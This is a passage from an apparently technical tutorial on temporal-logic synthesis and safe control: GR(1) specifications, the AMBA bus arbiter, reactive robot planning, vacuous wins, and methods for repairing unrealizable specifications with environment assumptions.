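A state now counts as a target only if the controller can stay safe from there, which is how the parking car avoided the wall. For two targets, the learner first computes how well it can reach each one alone. It then looks for a state in one target from which it can still reach the other.

The controller also needs memory. If a robot must visit a target at each end of a corridor, it must turn one way from the middle before its first visit and the other way afterwards, although its position is the same. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state. For two targets, they add the best margin so far for each target. For the other requirement, they add the best target margin and the worst hazard margin so far. They prove that no further information about the past improves the best achievable result, assuming finitely many states and no randomness in the moves. In experiments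 on continuous tasks, their training algorithm was safer, faster and more often successful than the methods they compared it with.

*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a large class of temporal-logic formulas. It rewrites a formula as a network of smaller problems, in which the solution to one defines the target of another. Computing a value for each part of the formula separately and taking the minimum would fail for the same reason that intersecting the two sets failed at state a of the six-state graph. With the network, reaching N targets in any order requires 2ᴺ − 1 reach-avoid values, so ten targets require 1,023.

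Recurrence needs a separate equation. "Always eventually r" holds if the controller can reach r and, from the next state, satisfy the same requirement again. The value therefore appears in the definition of its own target, so the earlier discounted equation may no longer be a contraction. The paper gives a new discounted equation that is a contraction and proves that its solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. This theory again assumes finitely many states and deterministic transitions. Controllers trained with an algorithm based on it worked on teams of real drones and a four-legged robot, but there is no proof that the trained networks are accurate.

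*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) instead translates the formula into an automaton, then gives the learner one subgoal to reach and others to avoid at each stage.

### When the right value still allows endless waiting

Even an exact value function may not produce a policy that reaches the target. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows this with a version of the two-state game. Without a discount, waiting has the same value as going, so a policy that always picks an action with the best value may wait forever.

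A discount breaks the tie, but by a margin that shrinks as γ approaches 1. If l is 2 in the first state and −1 at the goal, then under the 2021 equation going at once has the value 2 − 3γ, and waiting one step first has the value 2 − 3γ². The gap is 3γ(1 − γ), which is 0.27 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.0003 for γ = 0.9999. At the larger discount factor, a very small error in the network is enough to make waiting look better.

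So and colleagues instead find the shortest time in which the controller can achieve the best value, and choose actions that achieve it within that time. They prove that the resulting policies are optimal for a class of formulas that includes reach-avoid, permanent safety and repeated visits to several targets. The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and that the margins take only finitely many values.

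They also study a filter that only ensures that the controller could still satisfy the formula, as a shield that preserves liveness does. This filter guarantees that the formula will be satisfied if every "until" in it has a deadline. Otherwise, the agent can stall, as the orbiting car does.

In the demonstration, two agents on a grid had to reach a worksite within 60 steps, collect gear before entering, and repeatedly visit wood and a saw while staying exactly two cells apart. One agent's own policy steered it toward coffee or tea instead. A filter enforcing the whole specification still led the pair to complete the task, while a filter for safety alone left them deadlocked. But the guarantee does not cover the repeated visits, because they have no deadline. The full filter could therefore allow a policy that postpones the saw indefinitely.

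## A bus arbiter and a search robot synthesized from GR(1) specifications

Some tasks must be repeated forever but have no deadlines, so a filter that only keeps them possible can let an agent postpone them forever. GR(1) synthesis constructs a controller that keeps performing such tasks if the system has finitely many states and the environment satisfies the specification's assumptions. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) describe the method in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* and apply it to an industrial hardware arbiter for a communication bus.

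The bus is defined by AMBA, a standard from the chip designer Arm, and connects the parts of a chip. Up to 16 clients, such as processor cores, request the bus to exchange data with up to 16 passive devices. The arbiter decides which client gets it. The arbiter must never grant the bus to two clients at once, and it must eventually grant the bus to any client that keeps requesting it.

### The parts of the formula

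A GR(1) specification has the form

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ G F A₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Aₘ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ G F B₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Bₙ).

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the controller's guarantees. Each side has the same three parts:

- θᵉ and θˢ fix the starting values. All inputs to the arbiter start low, and client 0 owns the bus.
- ρᵉ and ρˢ are safety rules about what may change from one step to the next. For instance, the owner may change only after a step in which the device on the bus was ready.
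- Each Aᵢ is a condition that the environment promises to make true infinitely often, and each Bⱼ is a goal that the controller must reach infinitely often. The environment might promise that the device is ready. The controller might have the goal that client 3 either owns the bus or is not asking for it.

Reading the arrow as an ordinary "if … then" can let the controller win by breaking its own safety rule. Suppose the assumptions are that the environment keeps an input x true and that x equals an output y infinitely often. The controller must keep y equal to x and also make y false infinitely often, which is impossible while x stays true. It can still satisfy the implication by always setting y to the opposite of x, which breaks its safety rule but also makes the second assumption false.

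Bloem and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter reading, under which the controller must obey ρˢ for as long as the environment has obeyed ρᵉ, whether or not the promises are kept. The example is then unrealizable, so the designer learns that something is wrong with it.

Other requirements can often be rewritten to fit the form. The designer can turn "every request is eventually granted" into a recurrence goal by adding a variable that is true while a request is pending and requiring it to be false infinitely often. GR(1) cannot express the guarantee that p eventually becomes true and stays true forever. It also cannot express a list of requirements of the kind "if p holds infinitely often, so does q", each with its own p and q.

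### Three nested fixed points

In each step of the GR(1) game, the environment chooses the inputs, then the controller reads them and chooses the outputs. Pre(S) is again the set of states from which the controller can force the next state into S. The safety rules determine which moves are permitted, so they need no separate treatment.

Let Zⱼ be the set of states from which the controller can win when goal j is next. The algorithm computes

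Zⱼ = μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. [ (Bⱼ ∩ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (Pre(X) \ Aᵢ) ],

where μ marks a least fixed point and ν a greatest one. The sets Z₁ to Zₙ are themselves a greatest fixed point, and Z₁ follows Zₙ. A state qualifies for X in any of three ways:

1. It satisfies goal j, and the controller can force the next step into a state from which it can pursue the next goal.
2. The controller can force the next step into Y, which contains the states already known to be closer to the goal.
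3. The promised condition Aᵢ is false in this state, and the controller can force the next step to stay in X.

The inner fixed point, over X, is a greatest fixed point, so the controller may wait forever by the third route. If it does, Aᵢ stays false forever and the environment has violated its assumption. The middle fixed point, over Y, is a least fixed point, so the controller can take only finitely many steps towards the goal before reaching it. The outer fixed point, over the sets Z, removes states from which the controller could reach the current goal but could not then reach the others infinitely often.

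### Two clients and one bus

A small example illustrates all three. Two clients always want the bus. The states are 1r, 2r, 1w and 2w, where the number is the client that owns the bus and the letter shows whether the bus is ready (r) or not (w). In each step, the environment decides whether the bus will be ready next, and then the arbiter chooses the next owner. The arbiter can change the owner only from 1r or 2r.

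From these two states the arbiter can also give client 1 a permanent lock on the bus. The game then moves to a fifth state, L, where it stays forever and the bus is always ready.

The specification assumes that the environment will make the bus ready infinitely often, so A = {1r, 2r, L}. The goals are for client 1 to own the bus, B₁ = {1r, 1w, L}, and for client 2 to own it, B₂ = {2r, 2w}.

Bloem and colleagues' program keeps a single set Z for all goals. Z starts with all five states, and the program updates it after each goal.

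| Pass | Goal | Y after round 1 | Y after round 2, which becomes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | client 1 | 1r, 1w, L | 1r, 1w, 2r, 2w, L |
| 1 | client 2 | 2r, 2w | 1r, 1w, 2r, 2w |
| 2 | client 1 | 1r, 1w | 1r, 1w, 2r, 2w |
| 2 | client 2 | 2r, 2w | 1r, 1w, 2r, 2w |

In the first row, Y starts empty and X starts with all five states. State 2r drops out of X because client 1 does not own the bus there, Y contains no closer state to move to, and the bus is ready, so waiting does not count. Then 2w drops out because the environment can make the bus ready and so move the game to 2r. The remaining three states, in which client 1 owns the bus, form Y after round 1.

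In round 2, the arbiter can move from 2r into Y by giving client 1 the bus, so 2r qualifies. This time 2w stays in X, because either the bus becomes ready, which puts the arbiter in 2r, or it never does, which violates the environment assumption. A third round adds no states.

State L drops out in the second row. The arbiter cannot reach client 2 from there, and the environment still meets its assumption because the bus is ready. The second pass leaves Z unchanged, so the algorithm stops. The winning region is {1r, 1w, 2r, 2w}, so the arbiter must never grant the permanent lock.

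Without the promise about readiness, the third way into X would disappear. State 2w would then drop out of the first row permanently, because the environment could keep the bus unready forever. The next goals would remove the remaining states one after another until the winning region was empty.

### The strategy and its memory

The arbiter needs more than the winning region to get closer to each goal, so the solver also saves that goal's successive sets Y. A state's rank for a goal is the round in which the state first appears in these sets. For client 1, states 1r and 1w have rank 1, while 2r and 2w have rank 2.

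The controller stores the number of the current goal in a counter. When it reaches that goal, it advances the counter, going back to 1 after n, and moves to any state in the winning region. Otherwise it moves to a state of lower rank if it can. If it cannot, it stays in the inner set X, where one of the assumptions about the environment is not being met.

| State | Counter at 1 | Counter at 2 |
|---|---|---|
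| 1r | goal reached, set counter to 2 | give client 2 the bus |
| 1w | goal reached, set counter to 2 | wait |
| 2r | give client 1 the bus | goal reached, set counter to 1 |
| 2w | wait | goal reached, set counter to 1 |

If the counter advances infinitely often, the controller reaches every goal infinitely often. If the counter stops advancing, the rank can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on the controller only waits, which means one of the promised conditions stays false forever.

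The counter is the only memory the strategy adds to the variables of the specification. It has n values, so four bits are enough for up to 16 goals. Sometimes a task requires less memory. In the example, the arbiter could change the owner whenever the bus is ready, since the present owner determines who comes next. If the bus had to pass through an idle state between owners, the arbiter would need to remember which client to serve next.

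Bloem and colleagues also shrink the strategy by merging two states when the step between them changes only the counter, which the specification does not mention. This reduces the number of states but tends to enlarge the compressed representation in which the solver stores them.

### What the computation costs

With m promises, n goals and a set Σ of possible states, the algorithm needs

O(nm|Σ|²)

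next-step computations, each of which applies Pre to a whole set of states. A direct implementation of three nested fixed points would take cubic time in |Σ|. The quadratic bound comes from starting each fixed point from earlier results instead of from scratch. An algorithm that handles states one by one takes time O(nm|Σ||T|), where |T| is the number of transitions.

These bounds are polynomial in the number of states, but each additional yes-or-no variable can double that number and so quadruple |Σ|². Solvers reduce the effect of this growth by storing sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compressed graphs that represent a yes-or-no function of many variables. A diagram's size depends heavily on the order of its variables.

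### The AMBA arbiter

The specification of the real arbiter has four assumptions and eleven groups of guarantees. The assumptions are:

- The device on the bus is ready infinitely often.
- A client that has locked the bus for a burst of transfers of unspecified length eventually stops requesting it.
- A client that asks for a lock asks for the bus at the same time.
- All inputs are low at the start.

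The liveness guarantee depends on the first two assumptions. A device that is never ready or a client that never releases the bus would block it for everyone else, as in states 2w and L of the small example. Both assumptions are reasonable because the AMBA standard forbids such behaviour. The second is not in GR(1) form, so Bloem and colleagues translated it into a three-state automaton whose state becomes an extra variable.

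Among the safety guarantees, the owner of the bus must match the arbiter's grant, which also rules out two simultaneous grants when the device is ready. No other access may interrupt a locked burst of four transfers, and no client except the default client 0 may receive a grant without asking. The liveness guarantee for each client i is

G F (client i is not requesting ∨ client i owns the bus).

A client that keeps its request active will therefore get the bus, but one that withdraws its request before its turn may not, because the formula also counts the withdrawal as success. The AMBA standard does not require fairness and would allow a fixed order of priority. Bloem and colleagues added the guarantee, and they point out that without it the arbiter would not have to serve any client.

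Synthesis took a few seconds for two clients, about an hour and a half for ten and about 21 hours for twelve. Computing the winning region, which determines whether the specification is realizable, took a small fraction of the total. Most of the time went into constructing the strategy, especially reordering the decision diagrams to keep them small. Ten clients took less time than nine, and Bloem and colleagues do not know why.

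For one client, the synthesized circuit was about the same size as the hand-written one. But it grew quickly with the number of clients, while the hand-written circuit hardly grew at all. For ten clients, the synthesized circuit was about a hundred times larger. It was also too complicated to modify by hand. Bloem and colleagues expected better methods of circuit generation to help.

The arbiter worked correctly with hand-written clients and devices. It served the clients in turn because the strategy cycles through its goals.

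The specification was more useful than the circuit. It is short and easy to change, and staff at Arm's help desk quickly found errors in an early version. Writing it took considerable effort, partly because the standard leaves many details open, but anyone writing the circuit by hand would face the same gaps. Bloem and colleagues doubt they would have reached a complete and consistent specification without the synthesis tool, since mistakes showed up immediately as unrealizability or nonsensical behaviour.

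An incomplete specification can produce a correct but unwanted arbiter. Kress-Gazit and Torfah consider a specification that requires only that two clients never receive grants at the same time and that every request is eventually granted. An arbiter that alternates grants between the clients, regardless of their requests, satisfies this specification. The AMBA rule against grants without a request excludes this arbiter.

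Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger later wrote a more complete and compact specification in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (2010), which Bloem and colleagues say is more efficient to synthesize than their own. The way a specification is written thus affects how efficiently it can be synthesized. In the original study, adding one variable for the current owner's request let the tool handle considerably larger cases.

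*Lazy Synthesis* (2012) considers constraints only when they are needed to rule out an incorrect candidate, and produced significantly smaller arbiters than an earlier method that considered the whole specification from the start. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) revisited the arbiter and synthesized it efficiently with Slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. It also found that the decision diagrams needed to be reordered during strategy construction, the stage that had taken most of the time in the original study.

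### A robot that searches for Nemo

An arbiter changes the owner of a bus in one step, but a robot takes time to move from one place to another. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) use GR(1) synthesis to decide where a robot should go next, and separate continuous controllers to move it there.

In the main example, a robot moves through a workspace divided into 12 regions and looks for a target called Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it sees Nemo, it must stay where it is and turn on its camera. If Nemo disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search.

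The only input is a yes-or-no sensor value, nemo, which is true when the robot sees Nemo. The outputs are the camera and one variable for each region, r₁ to r₁₂. The parts of the formula are then:

- At the start, the robot does not see Nemo, the camera is off, and the robot is in region 1, 2 or 3.
- The environment's safety rule is that the value of nemo cannot change while the robot is outside the four search regions.
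- The robot's safety rules are that it is in exactly one region at a time, moves only between adjacent regions, and obeys the instructions about staying put and using the camera.
- The robot's goals are G F (r₁ ∨ nemo), and likewise for regions 3, 5 and 8.

The specification includes no recurrence assumption about the environment, because the task does not depend on Nemo being there. The robot either sees Nemo or keeps visiting all four regions. It does not have to find Nemo, who could always be somewhere else.

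The 14 variables have 16,384 combinations of values, but the rules allow at most 16 of them, 12 without Nemo in view and 4 with him in view. Fixed rules about the layout and equipment can therefore make a problem much smaller than you would expect from its number of variables.

### What each discrete move requires

A move in the synthesized automaton might take the robot from region 1 to region 9. To carry out this move, a continuous controller must drive the robot into region 9 from any point in region 1 without entering any other region. Each discrete move is thus a small reach-avoid problem. The robot must also be able to stay in a region when the automaton requires it.

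Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume that the controller can set the robot's velocity directly and that the regions are convex polygons. They map each polygon onto a disk, solve Laplace's equation there with a formula, and map the solution back. This gives a potential function that decreases towards the exit. For robots that steer like cars, other researchers' controllers can replace this method, as long as they give the same guarantee for every pair of adjacent regions.

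The robot checks its sensors throughout each move, so it can change direction before it reaches the next region. This lets it react faster, but its motion then matches the game less closely, because in the game the sensors change once per move and the move then happens. If sensor readings kept changing the robot's destination before it could leave a region, it could turn back and forth without ever completing a move. Progress therefore requires the inputs to stay the same long enough for the robot to cross a region. An action such as switching a camera may also have to wait until the robot enters the next region.

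The guarantee assumes the sensors are always right. If the robot sees Nemo in region 9, or somebody picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, the automaton will probably have no valid transition and execution will stop.

In a more complicated task, a robot had to herd dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places in a workspace of 35 regions. Under the first version of the rules, the robot had to start herding any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, and any cat unless it was already herding a mouse. It was also forbidden to herd a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at the same moment, the robot could not obey all three rules, so the tool produced no controller. Kress-Gazit and colleagues fixed this by giving dogs priority.

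A second robot also joins the search for Nemo. The first robot reports where it has seen Nemo, and the second goes there and turns on a light. Each robot has its own specification and treats the other's messages as sensor inputs, so each automaton can be synthesized separately. The second robot's automaton has 55 states. Separate synthesis works only if the robots do not need to coordinate their timing, for instance to enter a room at the same moment.

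Synthesizing an automaton with a few hundred states took a few seconds on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, and one with 50,000 states took about an hour. Kress-Gazit and colleagues quote a cubic bound for the synthesis algorithm, but Bloem and colleagues later corrected the bound to quadratic.

### Tools and current uses

Bloem and colleagues list several early implementations, including Anzu, which synthesizes controllers, and Ratsy, which adds a graphical editor and help with debugging specifications. Slugs and Spectra are more recent. Such tools can handle industrial examples, but Kress-Gazit and Torfah observed in 2019 that hardly anyone outside research used them. They attributed this partly to the synthesized controllers being hard to read.

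In 2025, Georgescu and colleagues used Spectra to compute the winning region of a GR(1) specification and turned it into a shield for a reinforcement learning agent. The agent can then pursue other rewards, for example by pumping water when electricity is cheap, whereas a complete GR(1) controller would fix these choices in advance.

Such a shield preserves liveness but does not enforce it, because it uses the result of the outer fixed point and discards the ranks and the goal counter. In the bus example, it would forbid the permanent lock but let the agent leave the bus with client 1 forever.

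Even a complete strategy can satisfy the formula without doing the task. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that Slugs can produce a robot controller that wins by blocking another robot, so that the other robot cannot do what the specification assumes it will.

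## A delivery robot and a door: why a specification is unrealizable and how it is repaired

A specification is faulty if no controller can meet it, or if a controller can meet it without doing the task. A small delivery problem shows both faults.

A robot at A must take a parcel to B through a corridor two cells long, and it must never be in the corridor while the corridor's door is shut. At each step, the environment opens or shuts the door. The robot sees the result, then moves one cell or stays where it is. Let c₁ and c₂ mean that the robot is in the first or second cell of the corridor, and b that it is at B, where it stays once it arrives. The specification is

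G ((c₁ ∨ c₂) → open) ∧ F b.

The crossing takes three moves, but the door must be open for only two of them. If the door shuts after the robot reaches the second cell, the robot moves on to B in the same step.

There are two versions of the robot. One can reverse out of the first cell. The other tows a trailer and can't reverse.

### How much the robot has to assume

With no assumption about the door, neither robot can guarantee delivery. The counter-strategy is to keep the door shut for ever.

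The assumption that a shut door always reopens, G F open, was enough in earlier examples. It is too weak here, because the environment can forever alternate between opening the door for one step and shutting it for the next. A robot that enters the first cell finds the door shut at the next step. The robot that can reverse has to go back to A, and the one with the trailer is caught inside. If a robot stays at A until the door opens for longer, it will wait forever.

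Suppose instead that the door is infinitely often open for two steps running:

G F (open ∧ X open).

A GR(1) assumption of this kind can refer only to the current state, so the designer has to add a variable that records whether the door was open one step earlier. The robot that can reverse now has a winning strategy. It enters whenever the door opens, backs out if the door shuts, and gets through the first time the door stays open for two steps. It may need any number of attempts, so there is still no deadline for its arrival.

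The robot with the trailer fails even under this assumption, because it has to decide whether to enter before it can know how long the door will stay open. While the robot waits at A, the environment repeatedly opens the door for two steps and shuts it for one. As soon as the robot enters the first cell, the environment shuts the door, and the robot breaks the safety rule. If the robot never enters, it misses infinitely many usable openings.

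This counter-strategy has to react to the robot, whereas the other two are fixed timetables. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a fixed sequence of inputs that no sequence of outputs can answer correctly a countertrace. They note that one does not always exist, and none exists here. If the timetable contains a two-step opening and the robot knows the timetable in advance, it can wait for that opening and drive through. The robot with the trailer fails only because it doesn't know the timetable in advance.

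What it needs is an assumption about the moment after it commits itself:

G (c₁ → X open).

The door must stay open for one more step after the robot enters the first cell. This requirement and G F open are together enough for both robots. The door may still open for single steps as long as the robot stays out.

| Assumption about the door | Robot that can reverse | Robot with a trailer |
|---|---|---|
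| None | Fails if the door stays shut | Fails if the door stays shut |
| It opens infinitely often | Fails if every opening lasts one step | Fails if every opening lasts one step |
| It is infinitely often open for two steps running | Delivers by trying at every opening | Fails if the door shuts whenever the robot enters |
| It opens infinitely often, and stays open for one more step after the robot enters the first cell | Delivers | Delivers |

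### Winning without delivering

Suppose that a pressure mat lies beside A, outside the corridor, and that the door stays shut while anything is on the mat. The robot can drive onto the mat and stay there, so the door never opens again and the assumption that it opens infinitely often is false. The specification requires delivery only if the assumption holds, so the robot satisfies it without delivering the parcel. This is called a vacuous win. The stricter reading of GR(1) that Bloem and colleagues prefer does not exclude this win, because the robot breaks none of its own safety rules by staying on the mat.

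The mat can also hide a mistake. If the only assumption is that the door opens infinitely often, neither robot can guarantee delivery. A synthesis tool would report this without the mat, but with the mat it reports that the specification is realizable and returns a controller that parks the robot on the mat.

A designer who notices the problem can change the assumption to "infinitely often, the door is open or the robot is on the mat". A robot that parks on the mat then keeps the assumption true but fails to deliver, so it violates the specification. This repair only works if the designer finds every way the robot can make the assumption false.

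Majumdar and colleagues exclude all of them by also requiring that, after any finite beginning of a run, the environment still has some way to continue that meets its recurrence assumptions. They call a strategy with this property non-conflicting. A strategy that keeps the robot on the mat for ever lacks this property, because the environment can then never open the door. With this condition added, the specification that assumes only G F open is correctly unrealizable again.

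The designer can't add the condition to the specification as another LTL formula, because the condition concerns what could still happen at each point, and an LTL formula describes one run at a time. Majumdar and colleagues therefore change the GR(1) algorithm, which normally lets the controller wait for as long as an assumption remains unmet. They nest a fourth fixed point inside the usual three, so that the controller may wait only where some sequence of moves by both players leads towards the goal. When the next move in that sequence is the controller's, the controller has to make it. Every such sequence from the mat begins with the robot driving off.

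Their own example is a maze with two rows of three cells, where the only passage between the rows is in the middle column. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that another robot, a moving obstacle, visits the other two corners infinitely often. The synthesis tool Slugs found a strategy in which the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then occupies the lower left corner forever. If the obstacle is slow to start, the robot stays in the passage instead. The modified algorithm produces a strategy in which the robot lets the obstacle through and then goes to its own corners.

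Majumdar and colleagues measured the computation required on larger mazes. They also ran a version in which the obstacle could jump over the robot, so the robot could not block it.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary GR(1) | Non-conflicting | Ordinary GR(1), blocking impossible | Non-conflicting, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s | 1,513 states, 13 s |
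| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

When blocking was possible, the ordinary algorithm always produced a robot that blocked, so its small strategies are no use. In the 20-row maze, most of the difference in strategy size disappears once blocking is impossible, because both robots then have to do the task. The modified algorithm was still slower. The number of next-step computations on sets of states still grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but an implementation that handles states one by one has a worse bound than it does for ordinary synthesis.

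The condition guarantees only that the environment has some way to satisfy its assumptions, and the real environment may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to the lower left corner to recharge before going to the upper right. A non-conflicting robot may leave the route to the upper right open but block the way to the charger.

### Finding the requirements that conflict

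When a tool reports that a specification is unrealizable, the designer first has to find out why. In the door example, a counter-strategy shows the reason, but the counter-strategy for a large specification may be too big to read. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe several tools that help, including some that prune the irrelevant parts of a counter-strategy and one that plays the environment while the user tries to steer the robot to its goal.

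Another aid is the unrealizable core, a part of the specification that is unrealizable by itself. A core is minimal if removing any one requirement makes the rest realizable. Suppose the delivery robot must also switch on a lamp in the corridor. With no assumption about the door, the minimal core consists of three requirements: deliver the parcel, stay out of the corridor while the door is shut, and move at most one cell at a time. Without the first, the robot can stay at A. Without the second, it can drive through while the door is shut, and without the third, it can jump straight from A to B. The lamp requirement is not in the core, so changing it can't make the specification realizable.

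A specification may have several minimal cores, and the designer has to resolve them all. In the arbiter with an availability signal, each of the two processes has its own core, which consists of the requirement to answer that process's requests and the rule against grants while the resource is unavailable. Kress-Gazit and Torfah resolve both cores without adding an assumption by weakening the two service requirements. The arbiter then has to answer a request only once the resource is available, and not at all if it never becomes available.

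The delivery goal can be weakened in the same way:

F (open ∧ X open) → F b.

The robot now has to deliver only if the door is at some point open for two consecutive steps. The robot that can reverse meets this goal with no assumption about the door by trying at every opening, as before. The robot with the trailer does not meet it, because the environment can still shut the door whenever the robot enters.

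### Computing an assumption from the game

The other kind of repair adds an assumption about the environment. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) studied this repair in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* after writing several unrealizable hardware specifications. In a simplified version of one, the system must eventually grant every request, but it may not give a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. An environment that always sends cancel makes this impossible. Assuming that cancel never comes makes the specification realizable, but the system can then ignore the signal. Assuming that cancel is infinitely often absent is better, although it restricts the environment even when nobody has made a request.

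They set two conditions on an assumption. First, the environment must be able to keep it whatever the system does, so that the system cannot win vacuously by forcing the environment to break it. With the mat in place, "the door opens infinitely often" fails this condition. Second, the assumption should be as weak as possible, so that the controller works in as many environments as possible.

The second demand is hard to make precise because there may be no single weakest assumption. In one of their examples, a system has to hold an output high until one input arrives, or hold it low until another input arrives. A robot that must choose once and for all which of two doors to wait at has the same problem. Assuming that the left door will open is enough, and so is assuming that the right door will. Assuming only that at least one will open is not enough, because the robot doesn't know which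 to choose. Any assumption weaker than both of the sufficient ones would also allow either door to be the one that opens, so it would be insufficient for the same reason.

A logically weaker assumption can also be worse. Suppose that an output must go high one step after each input signal and may never stay high for two steps. The natural assumption is that the input never comes twice in a row. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a weaker one that lets the environment break this rule if the system raises its output without an input signal one step earlier. The system must then avoid raising its output in that case, so the assumption has added a requirement to the system.

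Their algorithm therefore works on the game graph and restricts only the environment's moves. It has two stages:

1. It finds the states from which the two players could meet the specification if they cooperated, and forbids every environment move that leads out of this set. This gives the unique smallest safety assumption that does not restrict the system, and it takes polynomial time.
2. It adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining environment moves. If the game returns infinitely often to a state with such a move, the environment must make that move infinitely often.

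For the robot with the trailer, the only forbidden move is shutting the door while the robot is in the first cell, because nothing the players do afterwards can repair the violation. The assumption G (c₁ → X open) rules out exactly this move. The only fairness condition needed is that the door opens infinitely often if the robot keeps waiting at A. The algorithm therefore produces the assumptions in the last row of the table.

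For the robot that can reverse, the algorithm forbids nothing, because the robot can always back out and try again. It needs two fairness conditions, one for opening the door while the robot is at A and one for keeping it open while the robot is in the first cell. These conditions differ from assuming that the door is open for two consecutive steps infinitely often. The door can meet them with only single-step openings if the robot never enters, and it can violate them despite infinitely many two-step openings if the robot always enters one step too late.

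Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether k fair moves are enough, even when the controller only has to visit some set of states infinitely often. The algorithm therefore finds a set from which no move can be dropped, which may not be the smallest. It starts with every environment move and goes through them one at a time, removing each move only if the controller can still win without it.

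To check each set, it treats the environment's choice of whether to make the fair moves as random, then tests whether the controller can win with probability one. If a random choice is made infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often with probability one, so the random choices behave like a fair environment. For goals that must be reached infinitely often, each check takes quadratic time.

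The computed assumption may be hard to read, which makes it hard for a designer to judge whether it is true. For the request and cancel example, Chatterjee and colleagues could not express the assumption in LTL and had to draw it as an automaton.

### Learning from counter-strategies

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, look instead for simple formulas that hold in every run of a counter-strategy they compute. The formulas are of three kinds: something eventually happens, something eventually becomes true forever, or one thing is at some point immediately followed by another. The negation of each formula is a GR(1) assumption that rules out the counter-strategy. The method adds one of these assumptions to the specification and, if it is still unrealizable, repeats the process with the new counter-strategy.

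When the door stays shut forever, the method yields three candidates: the door opens infinitely often, the door is never shut, and the door is never shut for two steps in a row. A door that opens for only one step at a time can satisfy the first and third, so those are too weak. The second makes the task easy for both robots, and a search that stops at the first success would return it, but it makes the rule about shut doors unnecessary.

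The method can't find the assumption that the robot with the trailer needs. Its candidates are negations of formulas that hold in every run of the counter-strategy. In some of those runs the robot stays at A, so no formula about what happens after it enters the corridor can hold in all of them. The method can still produce a stronger assumption, such as that an open door never shuts again.

Alur and colleagues know that a refinement can make a specification realizable and still miss what the designer meant. In an example similar to the request and cancel one, two of the three refinements they list forbid the environment from ever using its clear signal. The user chooses among the candidate refinements and also selects which variables they may contain. The search has a depth limit, so it may miss a refinement that exists.

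In a test on the AMBA bus, the method used a single counter-strategy with five states to recover a deleted assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often. Another of its suggestions would have prevented one client from ever requesting the bus after the first step.

Alur and colleagues also tested a lift that may move up only when somebody has pressed a button. Adding the goal that the lift visits every floor infinitely often makes the specification unrealizable, because people may stop pressing buttons. Their method generates two possible assumptions to add: that somebody presses a button infinitely often, or that somebody presses one after every step without a request. They reasonably prefer the first. A designer might also drop the new goal, since a lift that nobody is using may not need to visit every floor.

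Because these methods add assumptions one at a time, later assumptions can make earlier ones unnecessary. In *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) record which counter-strategies each assumption rules out. When they add an assumption, they remove any earlier one whose counter-strategies are all ruled out by the others. For the robot that can reverse, "the door opens infinitely often" rules out a door that stays shut. "The door is infinitely often open for two steps running" rules out that door and also one that only ever opens for a single step at a time, so the first assumption is no longer needed.

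In one of their examples, an existing method returned two assumptions when the second alone was enough, so the pair restricted the environment more than necessary. In their experiments, removing redundant assumptions consistently gave shorter refinements and took little extra time. An assumption is redundant here only with respect to the counter-strategies found so far, so the tool must still check whether the shorter list makes the specification realizable.

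### When the assumption is false

These methods all work from the specification and some guidance from the user, without checking how the actual door behaves. Kress-Gazit and Torfah caution that an assumption added to make a specification realizable may not be realistic. The synthesis tool can't detect an unrealistic assumption, so it reports success either way.

The effect of a false assumption depends on the kind of assumption. The robot that can reverse relies on the recurrence assumption that two-step openings keep occurring. If they never occur, it keeps entering and backing out, so it makes no delivery but stays safe. The robot with the trailer relies on the safety assumption that the door stays open. If the door shuts, the robot is trapped in the corridor, which violates safety as well as preventing progress.

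The safety assumption is easier to test, however, because a single run in which the door shuts behind the robot refutes it, whereas no finite observation can refute the assumption that the door opens infinitely often. The building's owner may also be able to make the safety assumption true by fitting the first cell with a sensor that holds the door open. Replacing the trailer with a robot that can reverse would remove the need for the assumption.

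Adding an assumption has another drawback when the robot has several goals. Suppose it must also return to its charger infinitely often. In a GR(1) specification, all the recurrence goals depend on all the assumptions, so if the door stops opening, the robot no longer has to recharge either. If the designer instead weakens the delivery goal to "deliver if the door is ever open for two steps running", the robot must still recharge whatever the door does. The weaker goal is therefore the better repair for the robot that can reverse. For the robot with the trailer, the designer has to weaken the goal much further, perhaps until it allows the robot to stay at A forever, or else find a way to make the door stay open.

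An assumption may also turn out to be false only after the controller is in use. In the preprint *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) start from an observed violation and weaken the assumptions until they allow it. If this makes the specification unrealizable, they also weaken the guarantees, but as little as possible.

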